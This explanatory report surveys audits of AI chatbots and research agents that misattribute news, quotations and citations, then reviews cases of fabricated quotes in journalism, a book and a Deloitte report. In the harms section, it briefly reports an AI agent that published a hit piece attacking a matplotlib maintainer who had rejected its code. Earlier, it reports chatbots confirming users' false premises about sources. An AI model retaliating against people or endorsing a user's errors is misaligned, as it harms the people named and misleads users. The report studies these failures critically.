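The toolkit lists errors in quotations and opinions separately. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented one quotation from the Unite union and another from the city council. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" accused Viktor Orbán of undermining democracy, although SVT, the Swedish broadcaster, had only reported what critics said. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of climate change and the Los Angeles fires. The analysis came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London,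 so the error denied Barnes credit and made ZDF seem to take a position.

These errors can also harm people in the story. In an answer to the BBC, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. The journalist who reviewed the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

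### Same-day news in 2026

Newer assistants do much better at finding facts. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they used an AI model to write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's reporting by six regional BBC services, in six languages. This produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers in total.

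Four of the six chatbots chose the right option more than 90% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 95.6%, just ahead of Grok 4 at 95.0%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 90.4%. GPT-5 managed 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini only 69.0%. All six did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages.

Multiple-choice tests overstate how accurate chatbots are. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated one day's test without the answer options, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. The format also hides most source attribution errors, because it scores only the option a chatbot picks, not whether its explanation credits the right newspaper.

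Three AI judges sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 67 of them, or 4.5%, the chatbot had attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place. That is about one in every 190 answers overall. The figure is rough because all three judges agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors. Some misattributed quotations fall under a much larger category, in which the chatbot found a page on the right subject but with different details. That category and failures to find any useful page together made up over 70% of the errors.

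Every question came from a BBC article, but the chatbots seldom cited the BBC in their links. Grok 4 did so in 28.5% of its answers. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study, gives 6.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-5 and zero for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini.

The other links aren't necessarily wrong, since another outlet may have reported the same fact independently. The BBC also tells many AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Suzgun and colleagues think that a company that obeys will cite the BBC less, and that Grok may cite it more because its crawling is looser. They also infer that most of the chatbots got their correct answers from secondary or derivative sources. The BBC would have lost the credit wherever those sources had drawn on its reporting.

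Local publishers are also at a disadvantage. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited the English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site.

Suzgun and colleagues also tested questions in which the user names the wrong source. In one, they asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article credited the figure, 53%, to the Center for Progressive Reform, so a chatbot that answers "53%" confirms the user's mistake about the source.

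Over four days, four chatbots answered English-language questions that each contained a false detail. Their accuracy fell from between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions to 70% for Grok 4, 55% for Gemini 3 Pro, 46% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 19% for GPT-5. Guessing would score 17%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%.

These results come from about 100 questions per chatbot that were designed to mislead, and Suzgun and colleagues warn against reading them as everyday error rates. They do show a cause of misattribution that the other audits miss. If a user's question repeated a rumour that Owen Teale had admitted the ferry was unsafe, the assistant could confirm it as fact, even if every page it found named the right speaker.

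### Wrong names and missing names

In May 2026, the startup Forum AI published *Introducing NewsBench*, a larger audit of four chatbots that covers 3,136 prompts and 12,542 answers on politics, foreign affairs, health and other subjects. AI judges graded the answers after being adjusted to reach 86% agreement with a panel of experts. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT had the lowest rate, at 9%, followed by Gemini at 25%, Claude at 41% and Grok at 43%.

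Wrong attributions count as factual errors here, alongside wrong dates and numbers, and have no separate rate. In one clear case of conflation, Claude credited two quotations about the Democrats' campaign strategy to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR, the US public broadcaster, had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Claude had the best average score for source quality, so choosing reputable pages did not prevent it from misreporting them.

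The audit's most quoted figure is that 90% of answers about US elections failed. It is weak evidence of how often assistants credit the wrong source, because an answer could fail for a factual error, political bias or citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. About 36% of the election answers had a factual error, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it would welcome the chance to review the data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not comment.

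An assistant can also leave the publisher out altogether. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested four models on 2,267 Canadian news stories at McGill University. ChatGPT reproduced distinctive content from the stories in 54% of its responses but almost never credited the newsroom, as Nieman Lab's *The Daily Digest* (2026) reported. AI Productivity lists the audit's figures for how often each model gave credit:

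| Model | Without being asked | When asked for sources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 16% | 97% |
| Grok | 7% | 74% |
| Gemini | 6% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 1% | 86% |

Leaving out the outlet's name is not a source attribution error as defined here, but it also denies the publisher credit. The wording of the question mattered too, as the models were far more likely to name the outlet when asked for sources. In the EBU's study, asking for one particular broadcaster's sources seems to have led Gemini to name that broadcaster whether or not it had used the broadcaster's work.

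### Correct AI Overviews with links that don't back them

The EBU left out Google's AI Overviews, which often did not appear for its news questions. *The New York Times* asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test them on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of over 4,000 difficult factual questions about general knowledge rather than news. The article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reported accuracy of 85% in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3.

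Correct answers often included claims that their cited sources did not support. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, covers 1,609 Gemini 3 answers whose cited text Oumi could collect. Of these, 39% were correct and fully supported by the cited text, 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. The cited text supported 67% of individual claims.

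An AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. The Overview linked to a Facebook post that did not mention the date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that listed both years. In another case, an Overview included the claim that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him. A reader could easily blame the Hall of Fame for that mistake.

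Answers seem to have become less well supported as they became more accurate, but the evidence is thin. Webb compares the two versions on only 158 questions. The share of answers that were correct but not fully supported rose from 37% to 56%. The *Times* article presents these figures as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's breakdown they are shares of all 158. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%.

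Oumi's method probably overstates the problem somewhat. It compared each answer with the passage that Google's link pointed to, so a fact elsewhere on the same page could count as unsupported. One unsupported side detail was enough to fail an otherwise well-sourced answer. Oumi's own AI model, a version of a product it promotes, made the judgments. The company checked a small sample of them by hand, including those on 25 correct answers, and found few mistakes.

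Google said that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version are within about three percentage points of each other. This mostly answers the complaint about errors, but not the one about what people search for. The errors also barely affect the finding about links, since a wrong entry in the answer key can't change whether a page supports a claim.

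### Have the assistants improved?

It is tempting to line the audits up by date. The table covers the assistants for which at least two of the audits give a failure rate:

| Assistant | Tow Center, February 2025: wrong article, publisher or link | EBU, May–June 2025: significant sourcing problem | Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026: wrong option | Forum AI, May 2026: any factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
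| ChatGPT | 67% | 24% | 15% (GPT-5) | 9% |
| Perplexity | 37% | 15% | – | – |
| Grok | 94% (Grok 3) | – | 5% | 43% |
| Gemini | – | 72% | 4% (Flash), 6% (Pro) | 25% |
| Claude | – | – | 10% | 41% |

The rows do not show trends, because the tasks, product versions, judges and definition of failure all changed from one column to the next. This applies both to ChatGPT's apparent steady progress and to Grok's apparent recovery and relapse. The rankings also changed. ChatGPT was the least accurate of the five newer chatbots in the study by Suzgun and colleagues, but the most accurate of four in Forum AI's study three months later. The Next Web was mistaken to cite Forum AI's study when it wrote that the Tow Center's numbers "have not improved", because that study did not repeat the Tow Center's task.

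Comparisons by the same auditor are more useful. The EBU's report compares the BBC's 362 answers from December 2024 with 237 that the BBC reviewed in the second round. The share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, a drop that is probably too large to be chance. Sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. Copilot improved most, from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's rate stayed at about 47%. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

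Differences between the two rounds complicate even this comparison. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which should have made improvement harder to see. But the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, so its better sourcing may have come from changes to its search software or from easier questions.

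NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard measured false claims rather than misattributed news, but the Tow Center saw the same trade-off between refusals and errors in the paid search tools.

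The assistants have very probably become better at finding the right facts, and most of them improved their sourcing between late 2024 and mid-2025. It is much less certain that they now name the right speaker or publisher more often, and Oumi's small comparison suggests that links can get worse even as answers improve. No one seems to have repeated the Tow Center's or the EBU's test as of early December 2026. Running either test again on current models, and counting wrong speakers and wrong publishers separately, would be a far better way to find out than comparing the existing audits.

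## How reliable are the citations in AI-written research reports?

A research agent's report can contain more than a hundred links, and few readers will open them all. People who audit these reports mostly check whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it. The share of citations that pass has ranged from 17% to 94%, depending on the system, how much it searched and the rules of the test.

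The approach goes back to Liu, Zhang and Liang's 2023 audit of four search engines that wrote their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human raters found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall) and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). These figures are out of date because the companies have since replaced or withdrawn the systems. Later auditors have replaced most of the human raters with models that judge the citations, which lets them check thousands. Most of these auditors report a measure close to precision and leave out recall.

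### Working links to pages that don't back the claim

The most detailed recent test is the one that Onweller and colleagues, at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, published in May 2026. They put 14 models, one at a time, into a research agent with web search and told each to write cited reports. The 130 queries came from two existing collections of hard research questions. Software then split each report into sentences, paired the sentences with their links and fetched the linked pages. Each pair faced three tests:

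1. **The link works.** Software checks whether the page opens. Dead pages, timeouts and blocked pages fail.
2. **The page is relevant.** A judging model reads the sentence and up to 5,000 characters of the page, and decides whether both are about the same topic.
3. **The page supports the facts.** A judging model compares the facts, numbers, dates and assertions in the sentence with the page. The sentence fails if the page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain.

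The paper calls the third result "factual accuracy", but it measures support, not whether the sentence is true.

| Model | Queries that produced a cited report | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
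| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
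| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the facts they were cited for. A reader who clicks a link will therefore usually reach a relevant page, which makes a bad citation hard to notice. The page's publisher then appears to be the source of something it never published.

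Newer models did not always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 percentage points above Sonnet 4.5 on support, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. None of the three open models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) produced a cited report for more than 40% of queries.

The test was probably smaller than it sounds. Every figure in the second column is a multiple of 1/30, and some, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 queries. Each model's results therefore seem to come from 30 queries or a multiple of 30. That is enough to distinguish 77% from 39%, but not to rank the many models between 45% and 59%.

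OpenAI's models wrote the most citations and scored between 39% and 59% on support, whereas Anthropic's scored between 52% and 77%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models trade accuracy for quantity, but a comparison between companies can't establish that because their models differ in many other ways.

### What more searching does to citations

To test the idea more directly, they ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with different limits on tool calls, which are a model's requests to outside tools such as a search engine. The table gives the share of citations that supported the facts:

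| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop is 42 percentage points, which the paper writes as "approximately 42%". Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 fell by 79% and Opus 4.6 by 28%. At least 92% of the links were working and relevant at every limit.

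GPT-5.4's decline was uneven. It lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150. Each of the two large drops depends on a single result at one end of the table. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of citations behind each result. That number may be small at the lowest limit, where the score of 78.6% could come from 11 citations out of 14. Results also shift between runs. In the main comparison, Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, lower than its score at any of the seven limits.

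Their explanation is information overload. A model that has collected more passages has more chances to mix up which page said what. This fits the older finding that models confuse namesakes more often when they read several passages together. But longer searches may also lead to longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The scoring rule could contribute too. It treats a link as covering the uncited sentences before it, so a model that writes longer passages per link will have more sentences checked against a page that was never meant to cover them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It is fairly good evidence that more searching did not improve support in these two models, but weak evidence of how steeply support falls.

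### Other benchmarks, other numbers

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, reported much higher scores. Their 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, came from specialists in 22 fields. A judging model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each statement from a report along with the link it cites, merges duplicates and decides whether the page gives enough evidence for the statement. With $T$ for the set of tasks, $N_{u,t}$ for the distinct pairs of statement and link in the report on task $t$, and $N_{s,t}$ for the pairs in which the page supports the statement:

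$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}}$$

A report with no citations scores zero. In April and early May 2025, the four research agents scored 90% (Perplexity), 84% (Grok), 81% (Gemini) and 78% (OpenAI).

The range of 78% to 94% that people sometimes quote from this benchmark leaves out lower scores. Two of Perplexity's search models scored 39% and 49%, and the 94% belongs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model with a search tool. A summary of the 2026 conference version of *DeepResearch Bench* lists more low scores, including 53% for Doubao Deep Research and 33% for an open-source agent running on GPT-5. It also gives Perplexity's research agent 83%, not 90%.

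*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, also scores citations, but most of its citation criteria reward a report for citing particular primary sources. Some deduct points for faults. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria for each of 100 tasks, of which about five concern citations, and Gemini 3 Pro judges whether a report meets each one. Perplexity's own agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored highest on citation quality, at 64.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary search tools scored 56.2%, Gemini's research agent 51.5% and OpenAI's 45.8%.

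The 64.6% is a share of points, not of citations. For example, a marking scheme might offer 10, 5 and 5 points for citing three documents and deduct 10 for one serious fault. A report that cites the first two documents and commits the fault gets 5 of 20 points, or 25%, although it did the right thing on two of the four criteria. The best citation result in *DRACO* rises to 76.0% when criteria are counted instead of points.

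Perplexity ran the test that its own product won, which is a reason for caution. However, the company drew the tasks from requests where users had been unhappy with its agent's answer, and it sent a task back for revision if its agent scored above 90%. Both choices should have made the test harder for Perplexity. The ranking also stayed the same with two other judging models, although the scores changed.

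*DeepTRACE*, an audit of both search engines and research agents, found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, which overlaps with all of these results.

### Why the figures differ

*DRBench Pro* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, warns that comparisons have to take account of settings, model versions and the definitions of the scores. All of these differ here:

| | Onweller and colleagues | Du and colleagues | *DRACO* |
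|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 14 models in the researchers' own agent | 4 commercial research agents and 12 models with search, spring 2025 | 5 research agent versions and 2 models with search, early 2026 |
| Unit scored | A sentence and its link, including uncited sentences before the link | A distinct statement and its link, as extracted by a model | A criterion in an expert's marking scheme |
| What the judge compares | The sentence and the cited page | The statement and the cited page | The report and the marking scheme |
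| Unclear cases | Fail | Fail unless the page gives enough evidence | Met or unmet, with nothing in between |
| Highest score | 77% | 94% (90% among research agents) | 65% |

What counts as a claim can change a score a lot. Suppose a report says: "The ferry dates from 1987. It carries 300 passengers. The regulator fined Brannock Lines in June." A single link to the *Courier* follows the last sentence, and the *Courier* story mentions only the fine. Under Onweller and colleagues' rule, the link covers all three sentences, and the story supports only one of them, so the score is 33%. If the judge in *DeepResearch Bench* ties the link to the last sentence alone, the score is 100%.

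The method of averaging also affects the score. If one report has support for 1 of its 2 citations and another for 90 of 98, the two reports average 71%, but 91% of all the citations are supported. Du and colleagues average by report. Onweller and colleagues seem to pool the citations, and they count reports without valid citations in a separate column.

The treatment of uncited claims matters even more in *DREAM* (2026), which scores open-source agents on "citation integrity" from 0 to 100. Two of the three agents scored 4.8 and 1.0, mainly because they rarely cited anything. One of these, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had the best scores for factuality and writing. A low citation score can therefore reflect missing citations more than false ones. A publisher whose work goes uncited loses recognition, while one that is falsely cited may have to answer for someone else's claim.

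It is less clear how much of each page the judges read. Onweller and colleagues mention the limit of 5,000 characters only for the relevance test. If it also applied to the support test, a fact near the end of a long article would count as absent. Du and colleagues use an outside service to collect each page's text, and the code page for *DeepResearch Bench* carries a warning that the service may fail to fetch some pages or receive different content from what the agent saw.

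*CompareDR* (2026), a November benchmark covering 360 reports from nine systems, separates citation errors from cases where the judge is uncertain, which a pass-or-fail score treats alike. Its judge can label a citation supported, partial, contradicted or lacking enough material, and may not treat a page that failed to load as a contradiction. It also gives a separate verdict on whether the claim is true according to all the available evidence, so a true claim with a bad link isn't mistaken for a false one.

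Errors by the judging models probably explain less of the gap. On 100 pairs from *DeepResearch Bench*, the judge accepted 96% of the citations that people accepted and rejected 92% of those that people rejected. At those rates, an agent whose true score was 80% would score about 78%. Judging models did worse on harder cases. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on a deliberately difficult set in which only 18% of the citations supported the facts. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, on a measure that penalizes both wrongly passed and wrongly failed citations and reaches 1 for a perfect judge. People make mistakes too. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts working without help correctly judged only 60.8% of claims whose answers the researchers already knew.

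The choice of system clearly matters, since *DeepResearch Bench* gives results from 33% to 94% with the same basic method. The scoring rules must matter too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 94% in *DeepResearch Bench* in the spring of 2025, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59% in a 2026 test that drew some of its questions from that benchmark, and it is hard to believe that citations became so much worse in that time. Scoring the same reports under both sets of rules would show how much each factor contributes, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

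*DeepResearch Bench* avoids comparing results from different judge models. When Google announced that it would retire the model that graded report quality, the benchmark planned to rank scores from the old and new judges on separate leaderboards.

### Models released since mid-2026

As of early December 2026, no published figure seems to show how often citations support the claims they accompany in research reports written by models released since mid-2026. The closest evidence is about slightly older models.

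*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (August 2026) had research agents find papers on calcium binding in a heart protein complex and report the measurements in them. Each agent ran five times. Agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models invented no citations. But the details they extracted, such as the species, temperature and binding constants, matched an expert-made dataset only 39.9% of the time for Opus 4.8 and 37.1% for GPT-5.5. The researchers compared the reports with the dataset, not with the pages the reports cited, so these figures don't measure how often the cited pages supported the reports' claims. They do suggest that a report can cite real papers and still have a lot of wrong or missing data. The agents' results also varied widely between runs, with Opus 4.8 finding 74% of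 the experts' references in its best run and 37% in its worst.

In October, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) reported in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* that the model's references were easier to verify when it reasoned for longer. This does not contradict the search-depth experiment, which varied how much the models searched rather than how long they reasoned. A reference that is easy to verify may still not support the claim it is cited for.

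### How often people get citations wrong

Human writers also cite sources that don't support their claims. Medical researchers have studied this for decades by comparing statements in journal articles with the papers cited for them. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 such studies and estimated an error rate of 25.4% (95% confidence interval 19.5% to 32.4%). They estimated rates of 11.9% for major errors and 11.5% for minor ones. "Quotation" here means any statement that cites a source, not only words in quotation marks.

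The 25.4% is probably too high. A 2017 recalculation, *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, pointed out that many of the original studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, although an article can cite one reference several times. If an article cites 100 references 160 times and makes 24 errors, that method gives an error rate of 24% instead of the correct 15%. Counting each use of a reference separately and applying one definition of an error to every study gave a rate of 14.5%, with an interval of 10.5% to 18.6%.

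*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) has since expanded the evidence to 46 studies and 32,000 quotations. It counts a reference as an error if it does not support the claim it is cited for, which is close to what the audits of AI reports test.

Research agents did worse than people in one audit and about as well in another. In Onweller and colleagues' test, 23% to 61% of the leading models' citations failed, well above the human rate of 14.5%. In *DeepResearch Bench*, 10% to 22% of the four research agents' citations failed.

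The comparison between human and AI error rates is loose. The human figures come from articles by specialists writing in their own field, usually with peer review, and people checked the citations against the cited papers. The AI figures come from reports on all sorts of subjects that cite web pages, and models judged the citations. The medical studies also separate major errors from minor ones, whereas a pass-or-fail test counts a rounded number and an invented accusation as the same failure. The human figures do show that it's unrealistic to expect every citation to support its claim. But an AI report with the same error rate as a journal article isn't necessarily as safe to rely on, because the article has named authors who can correct it.

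### Support without credit

None of these scores measures how often a report credits the right person or the original publisher. A link to the *National Dispatch* reprint of the ferry story, for example, could pass all three of Onweller and colleagues' tests and still leave the *Courier* uncredited.

The citation criteria in *DRACO* come closer because they reward primary sources, but a primary source need not be the original publisher. For the fine, the primary source would be the regulator's notice, so a report could earn full marks by citing only the notice, even if its information came from the *Courier*.

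If their judges catch a statement attributed to the wrong speaker, Onweller and colleagues and Du and colleagues count it together with wrong dates, missing facts and other errors. Hirsch and colleagues don't separate these errors either. The judge in *CompareDR* first decides whether the report attributes a quoted statement to the cited source, and then whether the source supports it. This is useful, but it checks attribution to a document rather than to a speaker, and a document can quote several people.

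In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the links they tested were invented. They say that made-up quotations and wrong author names still need systematic studies of their own.

In research on human errors, Jergas and Baethge counted indirect references, where an author cites a paper for something that the paper took from elsewhere, and found that they made up less than a sixth of all quotation problems. The audits of research agents described here include no comparable figure.

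## What harm has been shown to people and publishers?

The audits counted faulty answers but did not measure how those answers affected the people and publishers they named. The evidence of harm comes mostly from individual cases, and in nearly all of the best-documented ones a person used an AI tool and then published its mistake. AI tools have clearly attributed words to real people and organizations falsely, and some reporters and authors faced serious consequences for publishing those words. There is much less evidence of lasting damage to the people and organizations whose names the tools misused.

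### Quotations that people never gave

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular plotting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account that he identified as an AI agent, and the account published a blog post attacking him. The technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute on 13 February and attributed several quotes to Shambaugh's blog that he had not written. One began, "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives".

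In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that Ars Technica had not contacted him. His blog blocks AI scrapers, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations instead.

Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, gave a different explanation, according to Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Edwards said he was working with a fever and tried to extract exact quotations with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him understand why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words that he mistook for the original.

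If Edwards is right, ChatGPT paraphrased a real source and the paraphrase was wrongly treated as a quotation, but if Shambaugh is right, the tool had no source text and invented the words. Edwards's account doesn't settle this because it doesn't establish whether ChatGPT ever had the text of the blog post.

Ars Technica took the article down the same day. Two days later its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, confirmed in an *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations, and said a review of recent work had found no other problems. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that Fisher also apologized to Shambaugh. Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month.

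The invented quotations seem close to what Shambaugh had been arguing, so they probably did little harm to his reputation. He worried more that a major news outlet had put false statements about him into the permanent public record, where other people and AI agents could find them. His fear is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the quotations spread after the retraction.

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* (May 2026), a book about AI's effect on truth, misquoted more people and in more ways. Rosenbaum had disclosed in the acknowledgments that he used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen false or wrongly credited quotations in the parts of the book that the paper reviewed. It asked four of the people quoted:

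| Person | What the book quotes | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A passage comparing a language model to a mirror | Swisher never said it |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two passages credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made* | Neither is in the book, and Barrett says both are scientifically wrong |
| Meredith Broussard, professor at New York University | A passage credited to her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | The words are Broussard's, but they come from a 2023 radio interview |
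| Lee McIntyre, research fellow at Boston University | A sentence about efforts to undermine truth | The first part is accurate, but McIntyre did not say the second part in those words |

Barrett arguably has the most serious complaint of the four, because the book attributes to her ideas about emotion that she rejects. McIntyre, by contrast, said the ideas in the quotations fitted his work. In Broussard's case, the only error is crediting her book with a passage it does not contain.

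Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that 26 quotations failed scrutiny. Dividing that number by the book's more than 400 citations would not give an error rate, because some citations may not accompany quotations.

The book had been through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum says dead links and false document numbers were easy to catch, but some errors that read smoothly got through. He believes AI tools "fixed" some quotations during editing. That could explain McIntyre's half-genuine sentence, but it fits Broussard's less well, because her words were intact and only the source was wrong.

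The consequences Rosenbaum lists all fell on him: organizers cancelled events, and a podcast dropped an episode it had recorded. In the new edition he quotes Swisher correctly, and he checked the wording with her.

The story began when a *Times* reporter asked for the source of a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. An invented quotation from an unnamed person is particularly hard to catch because nobody can deny having said it.

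The *Times* later made a similar mistake. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, it published an AI-written summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him. This is a clearer case than the other two of a summarizer's output being published as someone's words.

### Scholars credited with work they did not write

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report on its welfare system that it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte. The report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law, with a book that did not exist. Her colleague Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the attribution. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field.

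Rudge later found more than a dozen fabrications. He told Accounting Times he had no doubt they were fake because he knew his colleagues' work. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

Rudge considered the false quotation from a judge the more serious error, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The report in effect audited whether a government department was obeying the law, so the quotation could mislead the government about what the law was. It also attributed words to the judge that were not in the judgment.

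Deloitte published a corrected version in early October and agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 (about US$290,000) fee, as Newsday (2025) reported. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a "tool chain" based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned, according to Business Now. The disclosure doesn't establish how the false references arose. A model given the real papers would be unlikely to invent titles, so the errors look more like fabrication by a writing tool than misreading by a summarizer.

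Deloitte said that the corrections did not affect the report's substance, findings or recommendations. If so, the false references contributed nothing to the argument, which supports Rudge's complaint that the report's writers cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it.

The government got a partial refund, and the scholars' remedy was a corrected bibliography. No one has reported that Crawford or the others lost work or standing. In November, Fortune (2025) reported fabricated research in a second Deloitte report, written for a government in Canada.

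### Invented staff at a real organization

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, often comments in the news. In September 2025, it described several articles containing quotations that its staff had never given.

The clearest evidence that AI was responsible comes from WinBuzzer, a technology site. On 26 June it published a quotation attributed to Corynne McSherry of EFF, with a link to an article she never wrote. The journalist, who is also the site's founder and editor, repeated the quotation in July and August. When EFF complained, he apologized and said he used AI tools for research, source analysis and citations. He had noticed that the tools invented quotations from EFF in particular, but he didn't know why. This may be because models were trained on so many real statements from EFF that they can easily produce a convincing fake, but that is conjecture.

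Some articles also invented people. The *Arabian Post* quoted "Linh Nguyen", whom it described as a privacy advocate at EFF, on the risks of neighbourhood policing by crowds, but nobody at EFF remembers a colleague by that name.

In June 2026, EFF named five more invented experts: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. All had appeared within two months on a site called News-USA Today, which is not the newspaper *USA Today*. EFF tried to reach the site and got no reply. The site then published an article quoting another invented person, "Jared Cohen", as EFF's executive director. EFF has not established that the site uses AI, so this may not be an AI error.

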